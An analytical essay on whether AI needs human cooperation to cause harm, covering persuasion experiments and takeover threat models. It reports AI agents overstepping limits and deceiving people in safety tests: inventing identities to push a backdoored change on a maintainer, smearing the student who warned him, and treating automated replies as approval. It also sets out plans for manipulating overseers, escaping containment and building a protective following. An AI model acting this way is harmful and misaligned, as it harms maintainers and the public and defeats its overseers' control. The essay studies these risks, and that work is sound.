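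The 78% and 98% figures aren't fully comparable. Contractors judged how good an argument looked, while the forum's users reported whether it had changed their minds, and people are not very good at predicting which messages persuade. But the forum result shows that an AI could persuade people who didn't know they were in an experiment.

The ChangeMyView experiment is much weaker evidence that AI can reach people than that it can persuade them. Everyone who posts on the forum has asked strangers to argue with them, so the AI didn't have to find a willing audience. Few other places online provide one. The false identities worked because nobody on the forum expects to check them. They would be harder to maintain with a person who wanted to meet.

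### Getting an audience without human help

To reach people by itself, an AI would first need accounts, which seem easy to get in large numbers. Tadepalli mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. People presumably set those up, but an AI agent could do much of the same work. If a platform requires proof of identity, the agent could pay people to post from their own accounts, which is already a common request on RentAHuman. Identity checks do make accounts more expensive, and platforms can delete the fake ones they detect.

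Having an account doesn't guarantee an audience, though, as the propagandists who replied to themselves discovered. Advertising brings people in, but slowly. At the response rate in Chen's experiment, an AI would have to show its advertisement to about 113 million people to get a million conversations. This would cost around $3.7 million, and the platform selling the advertising would have a record of all of it. An operation that size is difficult to hide, so the reach premise is fairly plausible for an unknown AI that wants to persuade the public.

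Difficulty reaching people is a much less plausible obstacle for the assistants they already use. More than a billion people use AI, and they start the conversations themselves, so the AI needs no account, advertisement or proof of identity to reach them. The human cooperation that the premise says AI needs is already in place, since companies have built the service and people open it every day.

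Even a weak effect could persuade many people in an audience that large. If 130 million people used an assistant like the one in the eight-week experiment, and it shifted support for some policy by 1 percentage point, that would be 1.3 million people, more than 20 times as many as the advertising campaign would persuade. The true figure could be zero, because the experiment couldn't rule out no effect, and its participants were paid to chat ten times a week, unlike most users. But the comparison suggests that an assistant's existing audience matters more than a large advantage in persuasive skill.

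At present, users are protected mostly because they talk to AI about things other than politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. In only 0.01%, or about 25 conversations, did the user ask whom or what to vote for.

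This protection weakens around elections, when it would matter most. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. The share about elections had therefore risen about tenfold in six weeks. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote when the contest was obscure, such as a judicial election or a ballot measure. In such contests, people are also likely to have the weakest opinions beforehand and the fewest other sources to compare.

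An assistant may have more influence over a choice someone asks for help with than over an opinion it brings up uninvited. The *Science* feature describes an experiment in which an AI quietly favoured one of two books, and 68% of people chose that one. If they would otherwise have split evenly, the AI changed the choice of 18 people in every 100. Choosing a book matters much less than choosing a judge, but in both cases the person has asked the AI for help.

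A company or an AI that exploited this position would risk getting caught. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people noticed at once. Subtler persuasion is harder to spot, but it still has to appear in the chatbot's replies. Velez and colleagues point out that outside auditors could ask a chatbot the same questions over time and check whether its answers became more political. These audits would work less well if the chatbot gave different answers to people who had used it for years, because auditors would see only the replies to their own test accounts.

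The position also belongs to the service, not to the AI model. An AI that copied itself to other computers would leave its users behind and have to look for an audience as a stranger, while one that stayed could keep its audience for as long as the company trusted it. Either could still try to influence a few chosen people, which doesn't require a mass audience.

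## Influencing a few people in key positions

Many harmful plans need only one person to cooperate. A clerk can approve a payment, a programmer can accept a change to software that thousands of companies use, and a supplier can ship an order without checking the customer. An AI can email that person without having an audience, so the reach premise hardly applies.

Average effects on opinion are also the wrong measure here, because an AI whose average effect is too small to detect might still find the one person in a thousand who will break a rule. A campaign that persuades one person in 2,300 is almost useless in an election, but that rate would be alarming if those people were handing over passwords.

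Experiments of ordinary size can't rule out rates this low. If none of 1,000 participants does what an AI asks, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, an AI that approached another 1,000 similar people would have a 95% chance of succeeding with at least one of them.

### A cyber test that reached real people

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to win this kind of approval from a real person, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI was testing how well agents could break into simulated computer networks. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions on the live internet.

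Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. They came from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, which OpenAI (2026) describes as misuse of outside accounts and services, with no attempt to persuade anyone.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means hiding malicious code in software that other people will install. It submitted a harmful change to an open-source project, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. The change needed approval from a maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. Mythos 5 researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press for approval. It kept trying for 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

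A student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer that the change contained malware, SC Media reports. The agent then tried to hide what it had done and used another fake account to discredit the student. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The attack doesn't seem to have failed for lack of social skill. The student had evidence about the code, and persuasion couldn't have changed what the code did. But a more persuasive agent might have won approval before anybody looked. AISI says that several cases came close to succeeding because stopping them depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

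Human attackers have got further by being more patient. From 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Other accounts, probably run by the same people, complained that the maintainer was too slow. He eventually gave Jia Tan the authority to approve changes, which Jia Tan later used to add a hidden way into other people's computers. An engineer discovered this in March 2024 after noticing that logins took half a second longer than they should.

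### What the test set-up contributed

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits. But as OpenAI points out, the instructions didn't specify what the agents could use the internet for. The instructions also didn't rule out social engineering.

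A mistake in some runs also led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules. That may have encouraged it to look outside them, but it doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because in other runs the agent broke the rules even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. Nobody was watching the runs live. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. AISI then stopped the runs within about an hour.

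The agent may also have believed that the maintainer was a character in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether it would have stopped if it had known the maintainer was real. They took the summary of its work that Mythos 5 relied on just before submitting the harmful change, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. In separate runs, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person.

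With about four pieces of added evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered that it would. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked anyway in 3 of 25 runs. The model often justified itself badly. For example, it took the maintainer for an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although human programmers who use AI assistants keep such files too.

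These follow-up runs were simulations, and the model may have suspected this. But they make it harder to blame the July attack on a simple misunderstanding, because the model's answers about who would be harmed had little effect on what it did. Five of the other six models tested also often attacked in situations where they said real people would suffer. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, more often noticed that it might be in a test of its behaviour, so its restraint is hard to interpret.

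### GPT-6 Astra in simulated projects

AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, again with the cyber filters off. This time, other AI models simulated everything outside the agent, including the software projects and their maintainers (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Astra carried out full supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of runs (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did on a smaller set of tests.

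Astra typically wrote malicious code for an outside project and invented people to submit it. Sometimes it made harmless contributions first, as Jia Tan did, or used other fake accounts to post supportive comments. In some runs, it argued against security reviews that had found the problem.

Astra attacked much less often when its instructions were clearer. When AISI told it plainly that anything not listed was out of bounds, full attacks in the ten scenarios most likely to provoke them fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites other AISI results from OpenAI's safety documentation, in which Astra attempted such attacks in 60 of 499 runs when it wasn't told whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when it was told not to.

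Astra's attack rate was about 12% in one set of tests and 29% in the other, so neither rate is a fixed property of the model. In OpenAI's tests, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, which reverses AISI's ranking of the two models. Astra often recognised that it might be in a simulation, which may have changed its behaviour.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking. The only reply it could get was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that no human had written it. An agent seeking approval may accept it from any source. Such requests can protect people only if the software stops and waits for a person to answer.

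The simulations measure how often an AI tries this kind of deception, but they are weak evidence of how often it would work, because an AI model playing a maintainer may be easier or harder to fool than a real maintainer.

### Scams and false employees

Fraud has real victims, so it is better evidence of how often people in key positions give in. Humans commit the fraud, but AI already does some of the work that used to require someone who could lie convincingly.

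In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected fraud at first, but then joined a video call with what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues. All of them were AI-generated. The employee made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million.

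The employee was used to following instructions from the finance chief, and the fakes only had to be believable for the length of a call, so the criminals didn't have to be persuasive in the way a champion debater is. The influence premise leaves out this kind of impersonation. A phone call to the finance chief's usual number would probably have exposed the impersonation.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding et al., 2024) tested phishing emails on 101 volunteers. An AI searched for public information about each person and wrote an email designed to get them to click a link. About 54% clicked, the same as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary junk mail. Clicking a link is a much smaller step than approving a payment, and the volunteers had agreed to receive emails for a study. But an AI that only equals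 a human expert can still make targeted fraud cheaper, because it can research 10,000 people as easily as one.

Fraudulent job applicants try to become insiders themselves rather than persuade an existing employee. North Korean workers have taken remote technology jobs under false names, mostly to earn money for their government, though some have also stolen data. In July 2024, the American security company KnowBe4 announced that it had hired one after four video interviews. The applicant had used a stolen identity and an AI-altered photograph. KnowBe4 found out when the new employee's laptop started loading malware.

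In August 2025, Anthropic reported that such workers had used Claude to write applications, pass coding tests and do their daily work. Some seemed unable to program or to write professional English without it. This suggests that, with AI's help, a lack of technical or social ability is not much of a barrier to getting a remote job.

These workers still needed people in the United States. An American woman helped them get jobs at more than 300 companies and kept company laptops in her Arizona home so that the workers would appear to be in the country. An AI acting alone would need someone like her to receive the laptop, and a real person's identity to pass the checks, though it could pay for both.

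These cases show that AI-assisted deception sometimes works on people whose job includes being careful, but not whether it works one time in ten or one in 10,000. Arup's loss became public because the fraud worked, while nobody counts the finance employees who hung up on similar calls.

### A thousand approaches

An attacker that rarely succeeds with any one person can still succeed by approaching many. Suppose an AI approaches 1,000 people, and each has a 0.1% chance of complying. If their responses are independent, the chance that everyone refuses is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one person complies is about 63%. All the numbers in this section are invented.

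But people who refuse may also report the approach. Suppose each approach has a 0.01 chance of raising an alarm, and the first alarm ends the attempt. The 98.9% of approaches that lead to neither a success nor an alarm don't affect which comes first. Among the others, alarms outnumber successes by ten to one, so the chance that success comes first is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01) ≈ 9%

The attempt lasts only about 91 approaches on average, so the AI will rarely reach most of its thousand potential targets. Adding another 10,000 would make almost no difference.

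The next table changes the assumptions one at a time.

| Situation | Success per approach | Alarm that ends the attempt, per approach | Chance of success within 1,000 approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody raises an alarm | 0.001 | 0 | 63% |
| The first alarm ends the attempt | 0.001 | 0.01 | 9% |
| The AI chooses better targets | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% |
| Only one alarm in ten reaches the other targets | 0.001 | 0.001 | 43% |
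| People already know what to look for | 0.001 | 0.05 | 2% |

Choosing better targets mostly takes research. An AI might look for a maintainer who works alone and has complained of exhaustion, or a clerk who started last week. Targeting such people improves its chances even if it writes no better than before.

Avoiding alarms helps the attacker as much as being persuasive. Doubling the success rate from 0.001 to 0.002 raises the overall chance of success from 9% to about 17%, and so does halving the alarm rate from 0.01 to 0.005. A dull request that looks like routine paperwork may therefore work better than a moving appeal that people remember and mention to their colleagues. Dull requests are also easier for an AI with poor social skill to make. The same arithmetic applies when an AI pays helpers or hides the purpose of a job from them.

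Defenders can improve most by sharing warnings. If 1,000 companies each keep quiet about a suspicious message, the AI can move on to the next company, which won't have been warned. In July, a warning from someone outside the project helped the software maintainer. But a warning doesn't always end an attempt. In that case, the agent stayed and tried to discredit the person who had raised the alarm.

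An AI can get around shared warnings by acting quickly. The calculation assumes that it waits for each person's response before approaching the next, but software can send 1,000 messages in the same minute. Every message would then arrive before the first warning, so the chance of at least one success would return to 63%. A warning could still help if people could undo the damage, for example by freezing a payment, but it would help less with a stolen file.

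### What the arithmetic leaves out

Approaches by the same AI are not independent. If one experienced clerk sees through a story, others probably will too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a story is good enough to fool one person in 100, and a 90% chance that it fools nobody. The average success rate is still 0.001, but if nobody raises an alarm, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 approaches is about 10%, compared with 63% if the approaches were independent. An AI could recover some of the difference by varying its story.

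Attempts can also build on one another. In the July incident, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. A series of failures might therefore leave the next agent better prepared than the first, though defenders also learn from each alarm.

An AI may not have 1,000 people to approach. Many programmers maintain software, so an agent that fails to influence one can try another, but perhaps only three people can authorise a particular laboratory to handle a dangerous virus. Those three would quickly become suspicious if the agent kept approaching them. The people who oversee an AI are also few, although they already talk to it every day.

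Many institutions require a second signature for this reason. If each of two people has an independent 0.001 chance of agreeing, the chance that both do is one in a million, and 1,000 such pairs would give the AI only a 0.1% chance of success. But the second person often relies on the first. If the second signs 90% of what the first has already approved, the chance across 1,000 pairs goes back up to about 59%. A second signature helps only if the second person checks the request independently, preferably without knowing that a colleague has approved it.

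Getting somebody to comply once is also much easier than keeping them loyal. If a plan needs an insider to help ten more times, and there is a 90% chance of cooperation each time, the chance of getting all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Later requests might become harder, because the insider may have second thoughts or tell a spouse. They might also become easier, because having helped once could make the insider easier to threaten.

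But a single act can be enough if its effects last. The maintainer of XZ Utils had to give Jia Tan authority only once, and Jia Tan could then approve changes without his help.

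## Threat models that depend on influencing people

In some threat models, an AI manipulates its own developers, much as an attacker manipulated the maintainer of XZ Utils. In others, the AI has to win over the public or a few generals, or someone uses it to win over voters. All of these plans fail if AI can't influence people well enough, so they are the ones the bottleneck assumption would rule out.

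A common objection to these threat models is that the AI won't be the only persuader. Rival AI systems, journalists, colleagues and courts will be arguing against it. How much this helps depends on how quickly they respond and whether they get their information from the same AI.

### Talking the keepers round

Developers can restrict an AI by cutting off its internet access or requiring human approval for everything it does. In the simplest threat model, the AI gives someone with authority a reason to lift the restriction, such as a promised medical discovery or a warning about a competitor, and then uses its new access to copy itself elsewhere. The people overseeing the AI already talk to it every day, so the plan depends on whether it has the social skill to persuade them.

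One early proposal was to keep a powerful AI on a sealed computer, with a single text channel to its programmers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thought that a superhuman AI would persuade the programmers to let it out. Others replied that they could always say no, so he offered to play the AI himself. In March 2002 he played against Nathan Russell in a private text chat for at least two hours, having agreed to pay Russell $10 if Russell kept him in. In July he played against David McFadzean for $20.

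In the AI-box experiment, one person plays an AI and tries to persuade another, the gatekeeper, to let it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing the AI, won his first two games and one of three later games, according to *AI-box experiment*, an online reference article. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, another player describes winning two games as the AI, recommends preparing a script, and warns gatekeepers to resist any sympathy for the AI.

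Yudkowsky wrote down rules after the second game. Some made the AI's task harder than a real escape. The AI's player couldn't pay or threaten the gatekeeper, tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong words didn't count, and the gatekeeper could refuse for no reason. Others made the task much easier. A single gatekeeper made the decision alone, had to keep talking for the full two hours and couldn't consult a friend. If the gatekeeper asked for a week to think, the game skipped ahead a week. If the gatekeeper demanded a cure for cancer, the AI's player could announce one, and it counted as real.

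In the two games of 2002, a gatekeeper who gave in missed out on only $10 or $20, and might have done so to make people take AI risk more seriously. Nobody can check, because the players agreed never to reveal what they had said. Yudkowsky wanted to stop onlookers from insisting that the winning argument wouldn't have worked on them, but the secrecy stops anyone from judging whether it would work on a real guard. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if his five games had been a fair sample, three wins would be consistent with a true success rate between about 15% and 95%.

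The games are better evidence that at least some people are wrong when they feel sure an AI couldn't persuade them. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who wanted to contain AI in this way and said they couldn't imagine how it would persuade them.

Developers have since connected AI to the internet and to a vast number of users without any AI having to argue for it. The people overseeing it can still give it more trust, for example by letting it act unchecked or review the work of other AI systems. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post, argues that believing the AI will nearly always be in people's interest, unlike believing a salesman, and that the hard part will be noticing when something is off. To gain trust this way, an AI needs a good record far more than charm. An engineer who checks every recommendation from an AI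 that is right 99.9% of the time will do about 1,000 checks for each mistake found, and will probably give up long before finding the first one.

A developer can have a second AI check the first, but the check is much less useful if the second AI is a copy of the first, or if it learned from the same data and makes the same mistakes. The check may also come too late if someone has to decide within minutes. Yudkowsky suggested testing a committee of gatekeepers, in which anyone the AI approached privately could tell the others. Using such a committee, or giving a single guard a night to think, would weaken this threat model more than choosing a strong-willed guard would.

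### A following first and power later

An AI that has won over its keepers could still alarm everyone else. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a forum post whose author is "very uncertain" about it, describes an AI that deals with the public first. "Memetic" refers to ideas that spread from person to person, and the cocoon is the protection that such ideas could give the AI while it is still weak. The plan has five steps:

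- The AI can plan far ahead and understands people well, but it can run only in a few large data centres. If it tried to seize infrastructure and failed, people would shut it down.
- Its owners let it talk to very large numbers of people.
- It gains some devoted followers, and then a wider circle of people who benefit from its success.
- Restricting it becomes unpopular and expensive.
- Only then does it try to gain physical power.

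The author also explains why the AI wouldn't try to persuade only its keepers. If it won over only some of them, the company might split, and if it won over all of them, a legislature or a foreign government could still step in.

In the post's illustration, the AI builds its movement with messages that different people can read differently. The most devoted followers take them as something close to religion. More worldly supporters see the religion as a metaphor for a prosperous partnership between people and AI. The most cynical conclude that the AI will win anyway, so they may as well help. Both of these latter groups have a reason not to disillusion the devout. A movement like this doesn't require an irresistible argument. The author compares it to the political ideologies of the last two or three centuries, which people spread without superhuman help.

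The author scores how much present conditions favour the plan, from 0 for conditions that would surely prevent it to 10 for conditions as favourable as possible.

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Shutting down or severely limiting AI is unthinkable | 8 |
| Sizeable groups want AI to have more control | 6 |
| The wider public tolerates those groups | 5 |
| Companies fail to notice or stop manipulation | 4 |
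| AI can plan over long periods towards its own goals | 3 |
| AI can shift beliefs and attitudes | 3 |
| A movement already protects a particular AI | 2 |
| One AI is far ahead of all others | 2 |

These scores are subjective, but the low ones matter more than the high ones, since a single zero would stop the plan. The last condition looks the weakest. The leading AI companies are only months apart, and a movement might take years to build. In that time a rival AI could expose the plan, or take power by a faster route that doesn't involve the public. The author accepts this, and also that the plan assumes a long period in which AI can influence crowds but can't yet improve itself rapidly or seize infrastructure safely. If AI passed through that stage in six months, it would have little reason to found a movement.

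The highest score poses a different problem for the threat model. If shutting AI down is already close to unthinkable, that is probably mostly because of money and competition between countries. An AI might therefore have much of the protection it wants without having persuaded anyone.

Newspapers, churches and political parties would compete for the same followers, and a movement that reveres a chatbot is easy to mock. The author replies that people notice open threats faster than changes in ideas, and that democratic societies protect new movements, including strange ones. The company best placed to intervene may also profit from the followers' devotion. The evidence for this is mixed so far. Users attached to GPT-4o got it back in 2025, but OpenAI later limited access to it, so the author lowered the score for corporate permissiveness by about two points.

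The experiments on mass influence are also evidence against this plan, since eight weeks of subtle argument from an assistant barely changed its users' views. But an AI's followers don't have to be average users. A few hundred engineers and officials who are attached to it could be more useful than a million mild sympathisers, and nobody has measured how many such people an AI could find if it tried.

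### Linch's argument about early takeovers

Linch makes the broadest case that takeover would depend on influence. Linch argues that AI may soon manipulate people far better than the best humans can, and that many of the earliest routes to takeover need that ability. Linch therefore ranks persuasion among the most important abilities to worry about, and thinks many people in AI safety treat it as only one of many things to track.

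The argument covers much more than winning debates. Linch includes changing what people think others will do, such as making them believe that all the other generals support a coup. An invented case shows how powerful this can be. Suppose there are ten generals. One will join a coup regardless, and each of the other nine will join only if at least five others do. Without interference, only one joins. If an AI convinces each of the nine that six others have joined, all ten join, which is more than the AI claimed. None of them has changed their mind about whether the coup is a good idea, so a survey of their political opinions would not have detected the AI's influence.

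The generals can protect themselves by phoning each other. If five of the nine discover the truth and stay out, the coup has only five members. Each of the four who joined by mistake then sees four others, one fewer than they wanted, and has a reason to leave. This is the most favourable case for the objection about rival sources, because a few calls are enough to undo the deception. The objection is much weaker if the generals have only an hour to decide, or if all ten ask the same AI assistant what the others are planning.

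*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another forum post, argues that an AI wouldn't need to be much better than human persuaders for this kind of takeover. The post says that the leading AI systems already give whoever controls them enormous leverage, and that existing political systems probably couldn't withstand a superintelligent AI even if it had no faster path to power.

Both authors have since become less sure that persuasion will come early. In a later note to *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, the author guesses that superhuman mathematics and programming will arrive long before superhuman persuasion. Evolution probably selected strongly for the ability to persuade, because it affected who had children, but only weakly for skill at algebra. AI is also much easier to train on tasks where a computer can check the answer. The reward model in the British experiments needed tens of thousands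 of conversations with paid participants, while a program can test code in seconds. The author isn't confident in this guess, because language models already write good arguments for the US Supreme Court.

Linch doubted whether superhuman persuasion would come before fully automated AI research after a November 2026 METR report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and several forecasts that shortened people's timelines. If automated research comes first, an AI could become very powerful inside one company while having to satisfy only that company's staff. It might then acquire persuasive skill as one of many improvements, or no longer need any.

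This weakens the claim about the earliest routes more than it weakens Linch's wider concern. Linch also worries about harm short of takeover, in which persuasive AI leaves people with false beliefs just when they have to decide how to handle superhuman AI, or locks in preferences they would have dropped after more thought. Before research is fully automated, people will have to decide whether to allow it, and they will probably ask AI for advice. Ordinary persuasive skill could affect that decision a good deal, even if superhuman persuasion arrives later.

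### Campaigners and recruiters

People can also supply the harmful aim themselves. A campaign or a foreign government might use AI to win an election for a candidate who then removes the limits on their own power. The plan needs a model that will cooperate, an audience, an effect that lasts until polling day, and a winner able to do lasting damage in office. It depends mainly on reaching the audience, which the 2026 midterms supported, since most voters ignored the chatbots that texted them.

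Using AI to sway an election is the plan that rival persuaders can most easily counter, because the other candidates can buy the same models. If each side's AI moves voters two points in its favor, the effects cancel. They don't cancel if one side starts six months earlier, or if it controls an assistant that voters already consult while its opponents have to advertise for every conversation. Independent audits of popular assistants would weaken this threat model more than a general warning about AI propaganda would, because audits can identify which answers to distrust.

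Extremist recruiters need far fewer people. Suppose a recruiter's chatbot talked to 100,000 people and one in 10,000 committed violence as a result. That would produce ten attackers, even though the average effect would be too small for any survey to detect. These numbers are invented, and for ethical reasons there are no good measurements to replace them.

Researchers can at least measure whether models will try to influence people. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, describes a test that asks models to persuade a user of something harmful and records whether they try. When asked to persuade someone to join the terrorist group ISIS, Gemini 2.5 Pro alternated between sympathetic and coercive arguments. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tried in roughly a quarter of cases where the aim was plainly harmful.

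The follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, reported mixed results for newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on the plainly harmful topics, but they usually agreed to argue for conspiracy theories. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including requests to promote mass murder. These tests measure willingness to attempt persuasion, so they don't show that anyone would have been convinced. Recruiters can get around a model's refusals, since a modest amount of retraining can remove its safeguards.

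Family, friends and the police all argue against extremism, and AI can too, given how well it talks people out of conspiracy theories. But people who are joining an extremist group often stop listening to outsiders, and they can avoid any chatbot that would disagree with them. A recruiter who uses a company's chatbot leaves the company a record of every conversation, but can avoid this by running an open model on a private computer. Even then, a handful of recruits can cause a catastrophe only if they have the means to do so, and persuasion alone doesn't provide those.

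### What developers and the EU decided to track

Companies that build the most capable AI publish frameworks listing the abilities that could make a model catastrophically dangerous, and what they will do if a model acquires one. The question of whether to list persuasion is a practical version of the dispute over whether human cooperation is a bottleneck. OpenAI and Google gave opposite answers within six months of each other.

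OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk category. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) removed it and kept three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. To be tracked, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

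OpenAI didn't say in its announcement which of these tests persuasion had failed. It most likely failed the last, because opinions usually change slowly and can change back. It may also have failed the "measurable" test. Linch, who is far more worried than OpenAI, also thinks that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or hacking. But some influence has instant and permanent results, as when a guard is persuaded to open a door, and the criteria fit that case much better than an election campaign.

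OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through the rules for its models' behaviour, a restriction on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that this approach relies partly on monitoring how people use the models after release. These measures are aimed at customers and would do little about a model trying to manipulate OpenAI's own staff. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, objects that OpenAI didn't keep persuasion even as a research category, the classification for risks that don't yet meet the criteria. The commentator had thought its inclusion one of the best things about the original framework.

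In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind announced a threshold for "harmful manipulation", building on its earlier research into how AI manipulates people (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (Axios, 2025) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that it had developed new tests that included human participants. The manipulation study by Akbulut and colleagues came out of this work.

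Google and OpenAI both seem to think of persuasion as a slow danger, despite their opposite decisions. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) labels its manipulation threshold "exploratory". It recommends only moderate protection against theft of a model that reaches the threshold, on the grounds that manipulation does its harm more slowly and that society can defend itself. It recommends much stronger protection for AI that can fully automate AI research. OpenAI took the slowness of the danger as a reason to deal with persuasion elsewhere, while Google kept it on the list with lighter precautions.

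Google's threshold also covers only misuse by people. An AI that manipulated its overseers for its own purposes would come under a separate level for stealth and situational awareness, but that level's definition concerns getting around basic oversight and doesn't mention persuading the overseers. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, welcomes the update but criticizes the framework for still relying on Google's internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

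Having a risk category for manipulation also doesn't make a company's models refuse harmful requests. FAR.AI found that Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request while GPT-5.1 refused the worst ones, although Google had such a category at the time and OpenAI didn't. The category's threshold determines what a company does once a model is dangerously capable, and a model below it can still readily comply with harmful requests.

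The European Union sided with Google in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that makers of the most advanced models should assess. The others are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of control. The code covers the risk that AI could undermine democracy and fundamental rights by distorting what people believe or do through persuasion, deception or personal targeting, especially over long conversations and where people can't tell it is happening. This includes influence over individual decision-makers with a lot at stake as well as large populations, so the code covers targeted approaches that don't show up in average effects on opinion. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the EU's powers to enforce the Act's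 rules on these models were due to begin in August 2026. OpenAI signed the code, so it has agreed to assess manipulation in Europe, although its own framework doesn't track that risk.

OpenAI's position may change. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer suited the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes its new safeguards to two developments: an unreleased model's break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and early signs that the coming Astra model had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. Persuasion played no part in the rewrite. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level under the existing framework, and no replacement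 framework seems to have appeared by early December. Google was still assessing manipulation in October, when Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gave it its own chapter, alongside those on weapons and cyberattacks.

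## Threat models that do not depend on influencing people

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion but kept tracking biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. None of these obviously requires an AI that is good with people. But a plan that involves no persuasion can still rely on people's labour, permission or inattention.

### Winning by numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. He imagines AI systems that can do whatever a skilled remote worker can. If they all worked together against us, their numbers would make them dangerous.

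Training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky supposes that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ calculations a second to run. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, a little over 300 million years, or about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. If each copy took ten times as much computing to run, there would still be about 30 million. The copies could also earn money and rent more computers.

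The AI copies could do an enormous amount of thinking but no physical labour. Karnofsky accepts that if the AIs' aims became obvious, people could shut down the few places that hold most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need property that is safe from shutdown, which he calls an "AI headquarters".

Some of his suggestions for getting one rely on influence, such as manipulating allies or promising to treat them well after AI takes over. AIs too clumsy for that could still rent servers online by posing as customers, or use a company's servers for their own plans while sending it reports of profitable work. The company would have to be inattentive, but the AIs wouldn't have to change anyone's mind.

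The argument therefore doesn't require much persuasion, but it assumes more social skill than it seems to, because an AI that can do any remote job can also handle a suspicious supplier on the phone. Karnofsky gives good reasons to think that AI wouldn't need superhuman persuasion to win, but he doesn't show that a socially inept AI would win.

His scenario also requires a lot of human labour. People would build the data centres and connect AI to companies, vehicles and weapons, because this would be profitable. A hidden headquarters would still need electricity and spare parts, and the AIs could hardly build an army from the robots of 2026. They could pay contractors for some of this work, or choose a weapon that few people are needed to make, such as an engineered virus. But to outlast humanity, they would have to be able to keep themselves running without people.

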